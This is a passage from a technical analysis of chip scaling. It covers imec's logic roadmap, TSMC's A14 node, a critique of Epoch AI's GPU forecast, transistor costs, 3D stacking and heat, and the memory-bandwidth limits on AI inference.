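| N2, current | 2 nm | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14, 2028 | 1.4 nm | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10, 2030–31 | 1 nm | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7, 2033 | 0.7 nm | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5, 2035–36 | 0.5 nm | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3, 2038 | 0.3 nm | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

By imec's dimensions, transistor density rises 3.2-fold from N2 to A3, or about 10 percent a year. It would rise 44-fold if the node names were real lengths, and 64-fold by 2038 if it doubled every two years. Shorter cells provide about four fifths of the 3.2-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. From A7 onward, imec expects chipmakers to get much of this gain by stacking one type of transistor on top of the other.

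Wires have somewhat more room to shrink than gates. Cells go from six wires high at N2 to three at A3, which implies that the wire pitch falls from 22 to about 17 nanometres. That is close to the finest pitch a 0.55-NA machine can print in one exposure. But IRDS's *More Moore* (2016) warned that wire resistance rises so steeply at tight pitches that it could cancel improvements in the transistors.

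Actual processes differ from the roadmap. Intel's 18A has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and cells at least 160 nanometres high, so its logic takes up about a quarter more area than logic on imec's N2. TSMC's older N3 already has a gate pitch of 45 nanometres, the figure imec gives for A14. Roadmaps have also slipped. An earlier imec roadmap, which SemiWiki described before TSMC's N3 went into production, had a gate pitch of 40 to 44 nanometres at the 2-nanometre node.

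The IRDS projected that the combined shrinking of gate pitch, wire pitch and cell height would end around 2024. That projection was nearly right about gate pitch, which has barely changed since N3, but too pessimistic about cell height, which now accounts for most of the planned gains.

### What the A14 node offers

TSMC opened A14 for chip design in November 2026, when it released a nearly final design kit. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that A14 chips are expected to run 14 percent faster or use 23 percent less power than chips made on N2P, an improved version of N2. According to *台积电1.4nm制程取得重大进展！客户可以开始设计芯片了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 快科技, the speed gain applies at equal power and the power saving at equal speed.

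TSMC compares A14 with the original N2 in a paper for a conference on 12 December. IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) reports that A14 is 10 to 15 percent faster or uses 25 to 30 percent less power, and that density for the chip as a whole is about 20 percent higher. When TSMC announced the process in April 2025, it promised up to 15 percent more speed or up to 30 percent less power, with logic density up by more than 20 percent. The targets have held for a year and a half, and the density gain matches imec's dimensions.

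If an AI chip's die is already as large as a scanner can expose, 20 percent higher density means 20 percent more circuits. At the same clock speed, the die would do 20 percent more work and use 10 to 16 percent less power. How much cheaper this makes computation depends on what TSMC charges for a wafer.

The process should enter volume production in the second half of 2028, about three years after N2. Using 25 to 30 percent less power makes each operation 1.33 to 1.43 times as efficient, which is a gain of 10 to 13 percent a year over those three years. Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's progress since 2012 implies a similar rate of about 10 percent a year. The speed gain is smaller than the 2016 IRDS projection of 22 percent more performance per node through 2030.

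Part of the gain comes from design rather than smaller dimensions. TSMC offers fast "boost" cells and low-power cells that designers can mix within a chip, using the fast ones only where a delay would slow the rest of the chip. The follow-up process, A13, is due in 2029 and reduces chip area by about 6 percent.

### Testing the 2022 forecast

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimated when shrinking transistors would stop increasing the speed of graphics processors (GPUs), which include Nvidia's AI chips. Its model predicted that these gains would end between 2027 and 2035, when the best GPUs would perform between 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second on 32-bit numbers (FP32).

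Its researchers collected data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that two quantities explained almost all the variation in speed, the number of cores (small processing units that work in parallel) and the process size, meaning the length in the node's name:

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log10(cores) − 0.40 × log10(process size in nm)

According to this equation, doubling the number of cores makes a GPU 89 percent faster, and halving the process size adds another 32 percent. The equation is fairly accurate for the H100, which was not in the data. For the H100's 16,896 cores and 4-nanometre process, it gives 5.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, compared with Nvidia's rating of 6.7 × 10^13.

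The researchers then extended both trends until each reached a limit. For process size, they drew the limit at random from a range mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, because 0.7 nanometres is close to the size of a silicon atom. Once transistors stopped shrinking, a GPU in the model could gain cores only by using fewer transistors for each. The lowest number of transistors per core was 600,000 among all GPUs in the data and about 2.4 million among those used for AI, so the researchers chose limits around those values. Across 1,000 simulations, the median year was 2030 for the end of shrinking and 2033 for the end of all progress in the model.

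Current chips have reached the lower part of the predicted range. AMD rates its 2023 MI300X at 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s in FP32, and Nvidia rates its Rubin at 1.3 × 10^14. These figures agree with the forecast but are a weak test of it, because the range spans a factor of ten and starts at only 1.5 times the speed of the H100. The predicted end date can't be tested yet.

The model's main weakness is that it treats the node name as a physical size. Epoch AI acknowledged that process size is a somewhat made-up quantity, but found that it had closely followed the smallest dimension of real transistors. On imec's roadmap, however, the name reaches 0.7 nanometres in 2033, well within Epoch AI's window, while the gates are still 42 nanometres apart. By 2038 the name is smaller than a silicon atom, and logic density is 1.7 times higher than in 2033. The model could still be right about when a slowdown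 comes, even though nothing on the chip has shrunk to the size of an atom.

The model also used FP32 speed, which AI developers now care little about, and excluded tensor cores, the circuits that multiply whole tables of numbers. With these circuits, Rubin performs about 4 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, 30 times its FP32 rate. In the four years from the H100 to Rubin, FP32 speed doubled while 16-bit speed quadrupled. Designers gave the additional silicon to the arithmetic their customers use, so slow growth in FP32 speed is poor evidence that GPUs are reaching a physical limit.

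Epoch AI also noted that the model had no separate limit for heat, ignored chips stacked in three dimensions, and assumed that companies could keep paying for each new process. The missing heat limit and the spending assumption make the forecast too optimistic, while leaving out tensor cores and stacking makes it too pessimistic.

The paper's conversion to prices seems to leave out the price of the chip. It puts the final cost of computation at 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming that a GPU lasts three years. But that is about the total number of operations a chip running at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s performs in three years. At $30,000 per chip, the result would be 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. An H100 running 16-bit arithmetic already did better in 2023, at about 5 × 10^18 with electricity included.

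## What a transistor costs, and what stacking chips adds

TSMC's A14 process will fit about 20 percent more transistors than N2 on the same area of silicon. Each transistor gets cheaper only if the price of a finished wafer rises by less than that. For a whole wafer, Moore's formula for the cost of a working component becomes:

cost per transistor = wafer price / (working chips per wafer × transistors per chip)

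For decades, each new node shortened the smallest features by about 30 percent and so halved the area of a circuit. Wafer prices rose much more slowly than the number of transistors per wafer, so the cost of a transistor fell by 20 to 30 percent a year.

### From N3 to N2

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so every figure is a report or a rumour. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists $18,000 to $20,000 per wafer for N3 and $30,000 for N2. In an example from Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*, a wafer holds 586 dies of 105 square millimetres, and about 498 work at 85 percent yield. A common formula based on cell dimensions gives 215 million transistors per square millimetre for the densest N3 cells and 237 million for the densest N2 cells. A die of that size made entirely of these cells would have 22.6 billion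 transistors on N3 and 24.9 billion on N2.

N3: $20,000 / (498 × 22.6 billion) = $1.78 per billion transistors

N2: $30,000 / (498 × 24.9 billion) = $2.42 per billion transistors

On these figures, each transistor costs 36 percent more on the denser process, but the result depends heavily on the wafer price. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) put N2 wafers only 10 to 20 percent above N3, which would make a billion transistors cost $1.77 to $1.94. According to 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, N2 wafers did start at $30,000 by August 2026, but still cost only 10 to 20 percent more than N3 wafers. If both are right, an N3 wafer now costs at least $25,000, and a buyer today would pay nearly the same per transistor on either node, but more than N3 buyers paid at first.

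Densities are uncertain too. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports an estimate by the research firm TechInsights of 313 million transistors per square millimetre for N2, while TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025) gives 236 million. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* explains that the figure depends strongly on the assumed mix of cells, so a comparison of two nodes needs the same mix for both. The example also assumes equal yields, although a new process usually starts with a lower yield.

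The price of a wafer also differs from the cost of making it. TSMC told its customers in 2026 that all its advanced nodes would become more expensive. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reports that the company had seen memory makers get higher prices and wanted the same. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, expected base prices to rise 5 to 10 percent in 2027, with another 10 to 15 percent for customers who need extra capacity. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) gave a similar upper figure. Imec's roadmap has density rising about 10 percent a year, so price increases of this size could cancel a year or two of density gains.

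### Did transistors stop getting cheaper in 2011?

Zvi Or-Bach, founder of the stacked-chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre node, which reached production in 2011. Google's Milind Shah told a conference in 2023 that the cost had been flat ever since, according to Semiconductor Digest. Wafer prices support both claims for the step from 28 to 20 nanometres. A wafer costs slightly more than twice as much at 20 nanometres, according to IC Insights data reported by EEJournal (2018), so even doubling the density would not have made transistors cheaper.

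Intel disagreed. In 2015 it was still showing a chart in which the cost per transistor fell steadily, and even faster at 14 and 10 nanometres. Or-Bach (2015) noted this with some disbelief in *Intel -- The Litmus Test*. SemiAnalysis says in *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* that the cost kept falling at 5 and 3 nanometres, but only for companies that buy many wafers. It later estimated that N3 reduced the cost by about 15 percent at best, and expected the cost to rise for most designs.

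Differences in production volume explain part of the dispute. Each chip design needs its own set of masks, which costs the same whether the factory uses it to print a thousand wafers or a million. In a chart reproduced by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, the cost per transistor falls much more from node to node for a product that sells 100 million units than for one that sells 300,000.

Constantin's evidence for a halt in 2011 is a chart by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Constantin writes that costs have since risen to "$2.16" at 3 nanometres, without saying how many transistors that buys. The figure is probably for a billion transistors. The 105-square-millimetre die in the Tom's Hardware example costs about $40 on a $20,000 wafer, and at a typical N3 density of 183 million transistors per square millimetre it has 19 billion, or $2.08 per billion. Charts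 of this kind often use 100 million gates as the unit, as *Cost of transistors* does with figures from the chip designer Marvell, but a simple gate has four transistors, so that unit would imply $5.40 per billion.

Constantin's remark that transistors had not cost this much since about 2005 is hard to accept with either unit. By the rumoured prices, a wafer costs ten times as much on N3 as it did on the 90-nanometre process of 2004, while density has grown roughly a hundredfold. IBS's view has also changed before. In 2012 it projected that gates would cost more at 20 and 16 nanometres than at earlier nodes, but Jones (2015), in *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, reported that IBS found a different pattern at 10 nanometres.

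Nvidia's chips offer a rough test. The K20X of 2012, made at 28 nanometres, had 7.1 billion transistors on about 550 square millimetres, and roughly 100 such dies fit on a wafer. At $3,000 per wafer, a billion transistors cost $4.23 if every die worked. About 63 H100 dies fit on a $16,000 wafer, so a billion transistors cost $3.17 on the same assumption. The cost fell by a quarter in ten years, or by about 40 percent after inflation. If it had kept falling at the old rate of 20 to 30 percent a year, it would have dropped by at least 89 percent. For large AI chips, then, the rapid decline did end around 28 nanometres, but the cost kept falling slowly.

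Even that slow decline may now be over. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, models the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI die and finds it roughly flat until N3E, a later version of N3, and rising after that. He estimates $5.40 for N5, the node family behind the H100, and about $11 for A16, which follows N2. He is more confident in the trend than in the dollar figures. The $5.40 estimate implies that only about six in ten H100 dies work, but Nvidia can sell dies with some faulty cores switched off, so the true cost is probably lower.

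Doubling the cost of transistors would raise the price of an AI chip only slightly. The processor dies account for less than $960 of a B200's manufacturing cost, so doubling the cost of their transistors would add at most 3 percent to its selling price.

### Why each gain takes more effort

Bajarin estimates that a factory that can process 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion for N5 and $28–30 billion for N2 or A16. The newer factories cost more partly because the newest nodes change the shape of the transistor and move its power supply to the back of the wafer, so manufacturers can reuse less of their old equipment. Lithography also adds to the cost, since a 0.33 NA EUV machine costs around $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*.

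The factory costs about $5,300 per wafer at N5 and $9,300 at N2 when spread over five years of full production. That $4,000 increase is less than a third of the rise in the rumoured wafer price, from $16,000 to $30,000. The rest of the rise has to come from financing, extra processing steps, materials and TSMC's margin.

Research has also become more expensive. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. An 18-fold increase over some four decades means that the research effort behind each doubling of density doubled about every ten years. If research budgets stopped growing at that rate, progress would slow even if chips were still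 far from any physical limit.

### Putting one transistor on top of another

Chipmakers can also raise density by building upwards. CMOS circuits use two types of transistor. The n-type conducts when the voltage on its gate is high, and the p-type when it is low. A standard cell normally has the two types side by side. In a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), one sits directly above the other, which could double the density. Imec expects this kind of stacking from its A7 node onward.

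CFETs are difficult to make because some of the metal goes in before the hottest processing steps and has to survive them, as an engineer at the equipment maker TEL explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond*. But they have a real chance of lowering the cost per transistor. The structure is largely self-aligning, so one pattern can position both transistors, and it should need fewer EUV layers, according to SemiWiki's *Lithovision 2020* (2020). The saving is lost if the extra deposition and etching raise the wafer's price by the same proportion as its transistor density.

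### Bonding finished chips together

Manufacturers already sell processors with a second chip, usually memory, bonded on top. Each chip goes through the full manufacturing process, so its transistors cost as much as before, and the bonding costs extra. If the manufacturer can't test the chips before bonding them, their yields also multiply, so two chips with 80 percent yields produce stacks of which only 64 percent work.

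Bonding mainly shortens wires and saves area. A signal can go straight down to the chip below instead of travelling millimetres across the silicon. Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0* describes Imec's plan of the same name, which is to bond whole wafers with connections so fine that the layers behave like one large die. Bonding may also save money indirectly if each layer uses the cheapest process that suits it. Memory circuits, for instance, gain little from the most expensive node.

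### Growing more layers on the same wafer

Another method, monolithic integration, is to build a second layer of transistors on top of a finished one. The obstacle is that making good silicon transistors normally takes almost 1,000 °C, while the metal wiring of the finished layer tolerates only about 400 °C.

In May 2026 a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported in *Nature* that it had solved this problem with ordinary crystalline silicon. The team made silicon membranes at most 10 nanometres thick on a separate wafer, then transferred them onto the finished circuits. Bonding required no more than 200 °C and the later steps no more than 400 °C, according to SKIKK's *The end of Moore's law for chips?* (2026). Live Science's *New 3D silicon chip stacks circuits on top of each other* reports that the team stacked three layers of 625 transistors each, and that these transistors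 carried three to four times as much current as those made from rival materials. Van Gerven's *Silicon goes vertical with rollable transistor layers* (2026) reports that the stacked circuits took up as little as a third of the area of flat ones.

The team is preparing to move the process to an industrial factory, according to Illinois Grainger Engineering's *A new way to build chips*. The process is still far from the scale of a commercial chip, since an H100 has about 43 million times as many transistors as the 1,875 made this way.

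Other groups avoid the heat by using materials only a few atoms thick. *Three-dimensional integration of two-dimensional field-effect transistors* describes two layers, each with more than 10,000 transistors made of molybdenum disulfide. *Enabling static random-access memory cell scaling with monolithic 3D integration* reports that stacking such transistors reduced the area of an SRAM cell by about 40 percent.

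None of these experiments shows that the transistors would be cheaper. With L layers of N transistors each,

cost per transistor = (S + L × P) / (L × N × Y^L)

where S is the cost that all layers share, such as the bare wafer, P is the cost of processing one layer, and Y is the chance that a layer works. Suppose S is $10 and P is $90 for each chip. If 90 percent of layers work, a transistor costs 27 percent more in a four-layer chip than in a single-layer one. If 98 percent work, it costs about 2 percent less. Spare circuits could make up for some of the faults, but P remains, because each layer needs its own lithography and etching. Flash memory is different. Its makers etch through a hundred or more layers at once, which is why stacking made storage cheaper. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for logic.

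A buyer can also get twice the transistors by buying two chips. A two-layer chip at twice the price therefore improves price-performance only if its shorter wires save energy, or if it needs less packaging and spends less time waiting for data.

### The heat limit

Every active layer gives off heat, but a stack has no more cooled surface than a single die. An H100 draws 700 watts on 814 square millimetres, or up to 0.86 watts per square millimetre. Four such layers would produce up to 3.4 watts per square millimetre.

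Stacking concentrates a chip's heat, and shorter wires offset this only a little. Folding a chip into four layers halves its width, so its wires become about half as long. If wires account for half of the power, the chip uses a quarter less in total. But it gives off its heat through a quarter of the area, so the heat per square millimetre still triples.

The layers farthest from the cooler get hottest, because their heat has to pass through all the others:

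temperature rise = q × R × L + q × r × L(L − 1) / 2

Here q is the heat from one layer, R is the thermal resistance between the stack and the coolant, and r is the resistance between neighbouring layers. The boundary nearest the cooler carries the heat of L − 1 layers, the next one that of L − 2, and so on, so the second term grows roughly with the square of L and is 45 times as large for ten layers as for two. Designers can keep a stack cool by running it slowly, leaving parts of it idle or filling some layers with memory, which gives off less heat than arithmetic circuits. If they slow the logic down, the buyer pays for transistors that do less work.

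### How much density is left

Forecasts of what stacking could add have been optimistic. In 2023 Constantin expected advanced packaging and three-dimensional designs to raise density at least tenfold by 2030. In Imec's roadmap, which covers the logic in a single die, density rises by half by 2030.

An estimate from 2021 went much further. Nvidia's chips at the time had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre, and an industry roadmap implied a billion by about 2028, a 20-fold increase without any stacking. Stacking 100 layers of that density, each 30 millimetres wide and 40 micrometres thick, would make a block 4 millimetres high with 100 trillion transistors. Even that block would use about two billion atoms per transistor. Making transistors as compact in height as in width could reduce this another hundredfold.

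The 20-fold step now looks at least ten years late. The H100 has 98 million transistors per square millimetre. Multiplying the published N2 densities by the 3.2-fold gain that imec projects gives 760 million to a billion per square millimetre in 2038. Complete chips would fall below that, because they are less dense than their best cells.

Stacking 100 layers would run into the heat limit unless each layer used far less power than today's chips. At the H100's power density, the 3.6-cubic-centimetre block would give off 77 kilowatts. To remove that heat through channels inside the stack, as proposed in the 2021 estimate, water that warms by 30 °C would have to flow through them at about 0.6 litres a second. The manufacturer would also have to pattern each layer separately, so most of the gain in density would not make transistors cheaper.

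## The limits set by memory

More transistors make a chip faster only if its memory can supply them with numbers quickly enough. Engineers use a formula called the roofline model to find out whether arithmetic or memory limits a task:

speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte moved)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that memory can deliver. A task's FLOP per byte is the number of floating-point operations it performs for each byte fetched, and is high when a program uses each number many times after fetching it. A chip's ridge point is the FLOP per byte at which arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth limit a task equally, and it equals the chip's peak speed divided by its bandwidth. Ramkumar, Bharadwaj and Hameed (2026), in *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)*, point out that below the ridge point, extra arithmetic speed gains nothing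 without extra bandwidth.

Take a model with 70 billion weights (another word for parameters), each an 8-bit number, so that the model fills 70 gigabytes. It runs on a chip with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second and a peak speed of 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the figures for Nvidia's B200. To write one token, the chip reads every weight once and uses it for one multiplication and one addition:

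reading: 70 × 10^9 bytes / (8 × 10^12 bytes per second) = 8.75 milliseconds

arithmetic: 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP / (4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s) = 0.031 milliseconds

Memory therefore limits the chip to 114 tokens a second, while its arithmetic circuits could manage about 32,000. The task does 2 FLOP per byte, far below the ridge point of about 560, so with a single user more than 99 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle.

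The remedy is batching, or serving many users at once so that they share each reading of the weights. With 280 users, the chip does 560 FLOP per byte and reaches its peak speed, and each user still gets 114 tokens a second. If the chip costs $32,000 and lasts five years, the hardware cost of a million tokens falls from $1.77 with one user to about $0.006 with 280.

A language model needs much less memory bandwidth to read a user's text than to write a reply. *FengHuang*, a 2025 paper on memory for AI systems, finds that the model Qwen3 moves about 100 times as many bytes per FLOP when it writes as when it reads.

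### What batching cannot fix

A language model keeps intermediate results for each conversation in a KV cache, which grows with the conversation's length. Each user has a different cache, so the chip has to read each one separately.

Suppose each user's cache takes up one gigabyte. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, of which the weights occupy 70, so there is room for 122 users rather than 280. To generate one token for each user, the chip must read all 192 gigabytes, which takes 24 milliseconds. Each user therefore gets 42 tokens a second, and the total is about 5,100, a sixth of what the chip's arithmetic circuits could handle. More memory would make room for more users, but the total could not exceed 8,000 tokens a second, because the chip would still have to read a gigabyte of cache for each token.

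Batching also can't make an answer arrive faster than it would if the chip served only one user. At 114 tokens a second, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers takes almost a minute and a half. The operator can speed this up by spreading the weights over several chips that read their shares at the same time. Eight chips could in theory write 910 tokens a second for one user, but they have to exchange many small messages for every token. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, argue that the delay of each message then matters more than how much data the network can carry.

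Spreading the weights across eight chips also wastes memory. The chips have 1,536 gigabytes in total, and the weights fill less than 5 percent of that. *RPU* (2026) says such systems "buy bandwidth via capacity", and proposes memory stacks that hold less but are just as fast.

Mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent models, need even larger batches because each token uses only some of the weights. If each token uses a tenth of them, the chip does a tenth of the arithmetic per token but must still read nearly all the weights for a large batch. The batch in the example would then need 2,800 users instead of 280.

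### How fast bandwidth grows

Engineers call the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth the memory wall. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, or 55 percent a year, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, or 33 percent a year. They expect the gap to keep growing.

The chips that AI companies have bought since 2020 give a more mixed picture:

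| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point, 16-bit (FLOP per byte) | Ridge point, 8-bit (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 2.0 | 153 | – |
| H100 (2022) | 3.35 | 295 | 590 |
| B200 (2024) | 8 | 280 | 560 |
| Rubin (2026) | 19.2 | 210 | 910 |

The 16-bit figures for the A100 and H100 come from Ramkumar and colleagues, the bandwidths of the H100 and B200 from *HBM content per AI accelerator*, and Rubin's bandwidth and speeds from NVIDIA. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth grew 55 percent a year, while the speed of 16-bit arithmetic grew 42 percent and that of 8-bit arithmetic 72 percent. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has therefore grown mainly because designers sped up arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits. On Rubin, the 70-billion-weight model would need about 455 users to keep the 8-bit circuits busy.

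Rubin uses HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory. An HBM stack consists of several memory dies on top of a base die, with vertical wires running through the silicon. The standards body JEDEC specifies 2,048 data connections per stack, each carrying 8 gigabits a second, or about 2 terabytes a second in total. Rubin runs its eight stacks faster than the standard requires, at 2.4 terabytes a second each. The first HBM, in 2013, delivered 0.128 terabytes a second per stack. Based on the figures in the standards, bandwidth per stack has grown 16-fold in 13 years, or 24 percent a year. Bandwidth per chip has grown faster, partly because designers put more stacks on each chip.

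In June, SK Hynix showed a 48-gigabyte stack of HBM4E, the next version, that transfers up to 4 terabytes a second (Mujtaba, 2026, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*). It began shipping samples to customers the same month (Chen, 2026, *SK Hynix ships HBM4E samples to customers*).

Samsung wants HBM5 to double the performance of HBM4E. *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* (Tom's Hardware) projects about 4 terabytes a second per stack in 2028 or 2029. That seems cautious, since SK Hynix advertises the same speed for HBM4E. The article also reports that TSMC expects packages with 20 to 24 stacks by the end of the decade, for a total of 80 to 96 terabytes a second. That would be four to five times Rubin's bandwidth, but a factor of 2.5 to 3 would come from buying more stacks, which doesn't make bandwidth cheaper.

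### What stands in the way of faster memory

HBM sits beside the processor, so every wire between them has to cross the processor's edge. Doubling the width of a square chip doubles its edge but quadruples the area available for arithmetic. Designers could avoid this limit by placing memory on top of the processor, where wires can connect across the whole surface. Samsung plans to do this and aims for at least 2.3 times the bandwidth of HBM5 and about 70 percent less memory power, according to 许's *Hot Chips深度：HBM走向定制化与三维堆叠*.

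Heat is the main difficulty, as in other stacked chips. The base die is among the hottest parts of an HBM stack and is also the farthest from the cooler. Memory cells lose their charge faster when they are hot, so the chip has to rewrite them more often, which produces more heat. Stacking memory on a processor would add a much stronger heat source below.

Manufacturers can't keep adding layers either. A stack taller than 775 micrometres would rise above the processor beside it and obstruct the shared cooling plate. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* reports that SK Hynix thins the dies in its 16-layer stacks to about 50 micrometres to stay within this limit. The industry is discussing raising the limit to between 825 and 900 micrometres for 20-layer stacks. According to 许, Micron considers 16 layers feasible but sees many unsolved problems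 at 20, including heat, mechanical strength and yield.

Adding layers to an HBM stack mainly increases its capacity, since the number of connections stays the same. In *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*, Wang (2026) reports that the two companies plan to ship the shorter 8-layer stacks in volume from the second quarter of 2027, while Nvidia reconsiders the memory for Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra.

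### The energy of fetching a number

Fetching a number takes far more energy than multiplying it. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) gives figures for arithmetic, a small SRAM and HBM2 on a 7-nanometre process. *LLMET* (2026) adds figures for larger SRAMs on the same process, and a comparison of memory types by Ma and Patterson implies one for HBM4:

| Step | Energy (picojoules) | Compared with the multiplication |
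|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers | 0.07 | 1 |
| Read 8 bits from 8 kilobytes of SRAM | 0.9 | 13 |
| Read 8 bits from 40 megabytes of SRAM | 4 | 57 |
| Read 8 bits from 1 gigabyte of SRAM | 22 | 320 |
| Read 8 bits from HBM4 | 24 | 350 |
| Read 8 bits from HBM2 | 44 | 625 |

SRAM loses most of its advantage as it grows, because signals travel along longer wires. HBM4 uses roughly 3 picojoules per bit, estimated from a stack that draws 40 watts to deliver 1.6 terabytes a second. That is about a billion times the Landauer limit, so there is plenty of physical room for improvement. Moving part of the arithmetic onto the base die of an HBM stack would shorten the path and cut the power by a factor of two to three, according to Ma and Patterson.

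Batching saves energy as well as time. For one user, reading the 70 gigabytes of weights from HBM4 takes 1.7 joules per token. If 280 users share the reading, each user's share is 0.006 joules, less than the 0.03 joules the B200 uses for the arithmetic. Reading each user's own gigabyte of cache takes another 0.024 joules, which batching doesn't reduce.

Memory bandwidth is hard to increase much further when moving each bit takes this much energy. At 3 picojoules per bit, a package that moved 80 terabytes a second would need about 2,000 watts for its memory alone, nearly as much as a whole Rubin chip draws. Samsung is targeting only 20 percent more performance per watt for HBM5 than for HBM4E, so doubling a stack's performance would raise its power by two thirds.

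### Why memory cells have almost stopped shrinking

The dies in an HBM stack are DRAM, the same type of memory that ordinary computers use. A DRAM cell consists of one transistor and one capacitor, and a charge on the capacitor represents a 1. To read the cell, the chip connects the capacitor to a long wire charged to half the supply voltage V. The charge spreads over both, and the voltage on the wire shifts by

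signal = (V / 2) × cell capacitance / (cell capacitance + wire capacitance)

In a made-up example with a 1-volt supply, a cell capacitance of 10 femtofarads and a wire capacitance of 40 femtofarads, the signal is 0.10 volts. Halving the cell's capacitance reduces the signal to 0.06 volts, which is harder to tell from noise. A smaller cell therefore needs nearly as much capacitance as a large one. Manufacturers have maintained the capacitance by making capacitors taller as they became narrower, but very tall, thin capacitors are hard to etch and fill without defects.

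As a result, the capacity of DRAM dies is growing more slowly. It used to quadruple every three to six years, or grow 26 to 59 percent a year. According to Ma and Patterson, the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten years, which is growth of less than 15 percent a year.

Designers can't shrink SRAM cells as much as ordinary logic, because random differences between very small transistors make some of the billions of cells on a chip unreliable. A standard cell uses six transistors. Four form a loop that holds the bit, and the other two connect the loop to the wires for reading and writing. The transistors have to be well matched so that writing can flip the bit but reading can't.

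TSMC's densest SRAM cell has covered about 0.021 square micrometres since its N5 process of 2020, through N3 and N2. In October 2026, 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026) reported that the cell would shrink to less than 0.017 on A14. The often-repeated improvement of "over 19 percent" is a reduction in area:

area: 0.017 / 0.021 = 0.81, or 19 percent less

density: 0.021 / 0.017 = 1.24, or 24 percent more

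SRAM density therefore rises by at least 24 percent, rather than 19 percent. In November, Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* described the smaller cell as a target. According to IT之家, TSMC's conference paper now gives the same figure and reports that device progress and yields are on plan. Over the eight years from N5 to A14, the gain still averages less than 3 percent a year.

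Even at the new size, 70 gigabytes of SRAM cells would cover 9,500 square millimetres, nearly the area of twelve H100 dies, before adding any circuits for arithmetic. Some companies still keep a model's weights in SRAM by spreading them across many chips. In most AI chips, the denser cells will instead provide more on-chip memory for frequently used data, so the chips will access HBM somewhat less often.

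### Memory's share of the cost

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 percent, and the logic dies' share stayed near 13 percent. If logic dies had been free in late 2025, the components would have cost only about an eighth less. The shares are uncertain, but even when Epoch AI sets every cost to the extreme that makes logic's share largest, that share is only 19 percent.

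Memory's share rose partly because each chip has more of it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a B200 has 192. But memory also became more expensive. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The price of DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM, fell by about half between 2022 and 2025. They attribute the difference to HBM dies getting harder to stack and package as they become denser and more numerous.

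Buyers of complete chips nevertheless got more bandwidth for their money. At $32,000, a B200 offers about 1.9 times as much bandwidth per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Most of the price of these chips is Nvidia's margin, so Nvidia could absorb some of a rise in memory costs rather than pass it all on to buyers.

### Shortage or limit

In 2026 memory prices rose much faster. 许 reports that the spot price of HBM, which buyers without a long-term contract pay, rose roughly sevenfold. If Nvidia paid seven times as much for the memory in a B200, the chip would cost about $24,000 to make instead of $6,400.

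A shortage can explain such a jump, but a physical limit cannot, because the cells and stacks hardly changed. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. TSMC could therefore make more AI processors by making fewer chips for other products, but there was almost no HBM left to divert.

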